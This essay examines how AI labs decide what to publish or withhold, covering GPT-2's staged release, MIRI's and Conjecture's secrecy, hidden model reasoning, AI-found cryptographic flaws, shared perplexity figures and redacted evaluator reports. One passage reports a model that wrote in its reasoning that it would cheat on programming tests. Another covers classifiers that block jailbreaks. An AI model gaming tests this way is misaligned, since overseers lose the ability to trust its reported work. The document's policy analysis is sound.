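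The dates only partly support the idea that a lab must lead to influence its rivals. Rivals copied Anthropic's responsible scaling policy within months of September 2023, when Claude was clearly weaker than GPT-4. By the time embedded evaluators spread in 2026, Anthropic was at or near the front. One case of each kind is too little to establish how much being first matters, but the earlier case counts against the claim, made in an Anthropic comment on the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has agreed that Anthropic could have handled that comment better.

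*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes the most careful argument for wanting safety-minded companies in front. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause. If there isn't one, he thinks the best plan is for the careful companies to stop together just short of superintelligence and use their joint lead over the first careless company to do safety research. A careful company that quits early, on its own, wastes that lead.

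This partly answers CA23. Anthropic might be only three weeks ahead of OpenAI, but if both would stop, what matters is their lead over developers that wouldn't. Open-weight models were roughly three to seven months behind in late 2026, so the two companies together might have a lead of months, while Anthropic alone would have weeks. But the plan requires the careful companies to stay far enough ahead, which speeds up the field.

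It also depends on Anthropic trusting OpenAI, and Zarkesh expects it to fail on that point. The letter praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a first step towards agreeing on a pace. It warns that Anthropic will be able to find "perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism". On 4 December, eight days after the letter first appeared, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work with OpenAI, and argued that the measure was easy to game.

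## Which publication policies have AI labs adopted, and what do they cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic published their perplexity figures, which is unusual now that frontier labs reveal much less about how they train their models than Google did about the transformer. Two smaller organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture, also adopted formal secrecy policies. MIRI is a Berkeley non-profit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades. Conjecture is a London AI safety start-up that Connor Leahy and others founded in 2022.

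| Policy | What the lab withholds | Who decides | How long | Main stated reasons | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Most new research | MIRI | Until it sees a reason to publish | Not speeding up AI; letting staff think freely | None known |
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Larger models, training code and text | OpenAI | Nine months for the full model | Fake news, spam and abuse | Students released a copy after six months |
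| Conjecture, 2022 | Projects classed as private or secret | Its leaders and a coordinator | Until they reclassify the project | Not speeding up AI | None known |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Most capabilities research | Anthropic | No stated limit | Not speeding up AI | Nobody has measured it |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Training method and full reasoning | OpenAI | No stated limit | Monitoring, user experience, competition | DeepSeek had a similar model in about four months |
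| Google DeepMind, reported 2025 | "Strategic" papers on generative AI | Several senior reviewers | Six months | Competition, according to staff | Nobody has measured it |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on cryptography, 2026 | Affected algorithms, methods and dates | The labs, after consulting the US government | No stated limit | Giving defenders time | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI's loss record, 2026 | Training methods, but not the results | OpenAI | No stated limit | A basis for shared limits | Anthropic published its own figures 12 days later |

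### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The model could continue almost any passage in a plausible style. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released those in order of size, looking for misuse between releases, an approach called staged release. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

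The paper described roughly what to build, and by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced a full-sized copy in June. He decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI's staff and others, and it turned out to be weaker than the original. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, released theirs on 22 August. They put the computing cost at about $50,000, and argued that others could easily do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text.

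So the public had a full-sized model after six months instead of nine. When OpenAI released the full-sized original, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Holding it back may have prevented misuse, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

Staged release was more useful for collecting evidence. OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University found that readers rated the credibility of news articles by the full model at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest version. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

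### Secrecy by default

In November 2018, MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its research results internal unless somebody made a case for publishing them. MIRI worried that a better understanding of how minds work could help people build more powerful AI. It also thought its researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share.

Two years later, MIRI announced that its main line of undisclosed research had largely failed. Outsiders know little about what MIRI tried, so another group could spend years on the same failed approach.

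Leahy, who had nearly released a copy of GPT-2, ended up with one of the strictest policies. Conjecture sorts its projects into public, private and secret, and only named people may know the details of a secret one, even inside the company. Employees can't take a project to a new job if they never learned about it, and most publication policies ignore that kind of leak. But the secrecy also keeps colleagues from spotting one another's mistakes.

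Anthropic's rule is looser. In its 2023 essay on safety, the company wrote that it generally doesn't publish research meant to make models better at all kinds of tasks, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It does publish a lot of safety research, including the work on induction heads that helped outsiders design new models. Its policy surely keeps some methods from rivals, at least for a while, but followers stayed within months of the frontier while the policy was in force.

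### Delayed papers and hidden reasoning

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers also had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of the researchers cited said they couldn't imagine the company releasing something like the transformer papers now. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

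OpenAI had by then started to hide its models' reasoning from users. When it released o1, it said it wanted the model to reason without censorship so that staff could look for signs of manipulation, but didn't want to show users the uncensored reasoning. It also cited competitive advantage. Google and Anthropic began replacing some of their models' reasoning with summaries in May 2025, months after DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models, so they can't have been protecting the basic idea. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, harder because a rival's model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone.

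Hiding a model's full reasoning also makes independent safety research harder. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat on programming tests. An outsider who saw only a summary could easily have missed this. Anyone can read the full reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, so researchers who want to study how models reason often have to use a model from a company with one of the lowest safety grades in the industry.

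### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to decide such cases in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They thought AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where publishing a flaw often makes everyone safer. A software company can write a fix and send it to its users within days, but there is no similar way to stop people from believing fake news.

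Their framework comes down to five questions. Two concern what attackers gain from publication:

- Would they have got the knowledge anyway?
- Can they understand it and put it to use?

The other three concern defenders:

- How many more people would work on a defence?
- Is an effective defence possible?
- How hard would it be to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

Shevlane and Dafoe designed their framework for misuse, so applying it to a race means treating a careless developer as an attacker. In September 2024, DeepSeek was close to having the training method behind OpenAI's o1. Weaker developers weren't, but any of them with a good base model and enough chips could have used the method if OpenAI had published it. Publication would also have let more academics study how reasoning models go wrong, but no defence they found could have stopped a careless company from training one.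 OpenAI was probably right to withhold the method then, though doing so gained only a few months. After DeepSeek published in January 2025, withholding it protected very little. Publication policies need review dates to account for such changes.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published shortly afterwards, leads to a different conclusion. The method trains separate models as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. An AI model writes the training examples from a list of what is and isn't allowed. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. Anyone attacking Claude would soon have noticed the filters, and knowing how Anthropic trained them doesn't reveal what they miss. Other labs can copy the method if they control access to their models, but users of an open-weight model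 can leave the filters out. So the method was worth publishing, but the trained filters and the attacks that still get past them were better kept private.

The framework provides no way to weigh a few months' delay against lost research, so people who agree on all five answers can still disagree about whether to publish.

### A discovery that two labs made separately

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings, have not named the affected algorithms, and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

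In July Anthropic had been much more open about other attacks. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic appears to have followed a consistent rule of explaining attacks that can't yet hurt anyone and keeping quiet about those that might.

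Shevlane and Dafoe's questions support withholding the methods in December. The government's post-quantum standards already offer a defence because they rely on different mathematics, but organisations are slow to adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to switch their own systems and are now aiming for the first half of 2027. Until most organisations have switched, a published attack would help attackers more than defenders.

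It is unclear how long withholding the details will keep others from finding the weaknesses. If two labs found them separately, a third may soon do the same. The companies seem to accept this, since they point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. Their announcement also revealed that the weaknesses exist and that they are not in the post-quantum standards, which narrows the search. Someone with access to an equally good model may be able to repeat a model's discovery without reading any paper. That is presumably why both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

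People who run affected systems have received only vague warnings. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the agency separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information that same day, and Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

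Outside cryptographers also cannot check the findings. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog, explains that an attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to check, because its discoverers can send the code to anyone who wants to try it. Subtler speed-ups are harder to check. Even with a machine-checked proof, human experts may need to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. A lab could prove that it had a complete, practical attack without explaining it, by breaking a test key that somebody else had chosen, but doing so would reveal which algorithm was weak.

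### OpenAI publishes its loss record

Two weeks earlier OpenAI had given competitors information it could have kept. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and published OpenAI's record. If a model gave the tokens that actually came next in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

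If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two tokens in a text, its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, tested on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by 2% a year and is now falling by 14%.

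Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that. The figures could also show rivals that large gains in pretraining are still possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but had improved sharply by GPT-6.2, and that an internal model is further ahead. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the "rare transparency" and concluded that pretraining has not plateaued. A rival's managers could conclude the same. If they were unsure whether to use more of their chips for pretraining, they now have a good reason to, although they still have to work out how OpenAI made the improvement.

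After OpenAI published its figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic on 30 November to publish its own, and Anthropic did so four days later. Public pressure may deserve some of the credit, but OpenAI could hardly have achieved this by keeping its figures secret.

The two companies' figures still can't serve as a common limit. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes their scores, and perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI concedes that its test used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The labs would need a shared test text, kept secret by someone outside the labs so that none of them could train on it.

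### Claims that outsiders can't check

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress meets this threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

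METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, since the company also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about.

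METR studied Anthropic from August to October. Most of METR's team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Published benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9 in the main analysis, and between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty. METR's conclusion therefore depended heavily on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted. METR could say where a redaction mattered and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but it still warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

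AP (2026) left out most of the uncertainty when it summarized the finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The summary is fair, but readers could not examine the evidence behind it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out more from outside the company. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up were redacted. Suppose algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, and the computing power doesn't grow any faster. For AI to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, it would then have to speed up researchers' work by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, while the company told investors only that it "may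 imminently meet" the threshold. The redacted evidence might settle the disagreement.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and repeated Anthropic's argument that they could help other labs. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI doubled a lab's pace would come close to telling other labs how to do the same. But the policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects, without inside knowledge, that the redacted material included Anthropic's perplexity figures. If so, Anthropic published figures in December that it had treated as too sensitive in November.

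### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

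The labs feared that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. METR now has staff at both labs, so any such ban can apply only to individuals. A third person told Reuters that to judge a model's risk, evaluators may need information the lab regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

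Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI replied that it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. Stan adds that Reuters saw one contract stating that labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the lab's consent, so labs can choose whether to impose strict control.

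Evaluators can criticise Anthropic openly. METR (2026) wrote in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Redaction seems more likely to remove evaluators' evidence than their verdicts, but readers can easily dismiss a harsh verdict if the evidence for it is missing.

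### Telling caution from commerce

Labs often have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training text or method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time. Labs can also have self-interested reasons for openness. In a 2016 email that later became public, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needn't share its science forever, but that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

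It is easier to tell whether a lab is acting from caution or commercial interest when the two would lead to different choices. A lab that is mainly cautious should hide dangerous findings that have no commercial value, and publish safe ones that embarrass it. The cryptographic weaknesses fit the first case reasonably well, since neither company can sell an attack on the internet. The perplexity figures are a weaker sign of selflessness, because they make OpenAI look good as well as informing its rivals. One Google DeepMind employee told the *Financial Times* that the company had stopped a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, and had blocked another on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. If those accounts are right, neither decision had much to do with preventing harm.

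### Other ways to share

Delayed publication is the easiest compromise. In the invented example of the lab and its rival, the lab published a paper in month 3 and the rival had the method in month 7. A six-month delay would move that to month 13, but the departing employee would bring the method in month 12, so the delay gains five months. If the rival would have found the method alone in month 9, the delay gains only two. Delay works best for findings that outsiders need eventually but not urgently. It works poorly for evidence about current risks, because the models concerned may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Labs would find waiting easier if they could still prove who was first. Gregory Breit offered physicists this assurance by promising that delayed papers would carry their original dates. A lab can secure similar proof by publishing a digital fingerprint of a finished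 paper, which reveals nothing until the paper comes out.

Another option is to share only safety results, which is roughly Anthropic's policy. OpenAI similarly predicted in its 2018 charter that it would publish less in general but more about safety. This policy can be hard to follow because some work is relevant to both safety and capabilities, including RLHF and METR's evidence about how fast Anthropic is improving.

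Supervised access, which METR's embedded team has at Anthropic, suits information that the lab considers too sensitive to publish, such as details of its computing power and training. This works better than sharing nothing, as the August risk report showed. But outsiders must then trust a few people whom the lab selected instead of the lab itself, and the many academics who aren't among them still have no access.

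Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In 2019 she led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release. Four outside institutions got the larger models early and studied how people might misuse them. Labs could give researchers similar access to models' hidden reasoning. Universities could read it if they agreed not to train models on it. The lab would have a fixed deadline to object to a paper, and an outside body would rule on its objections.
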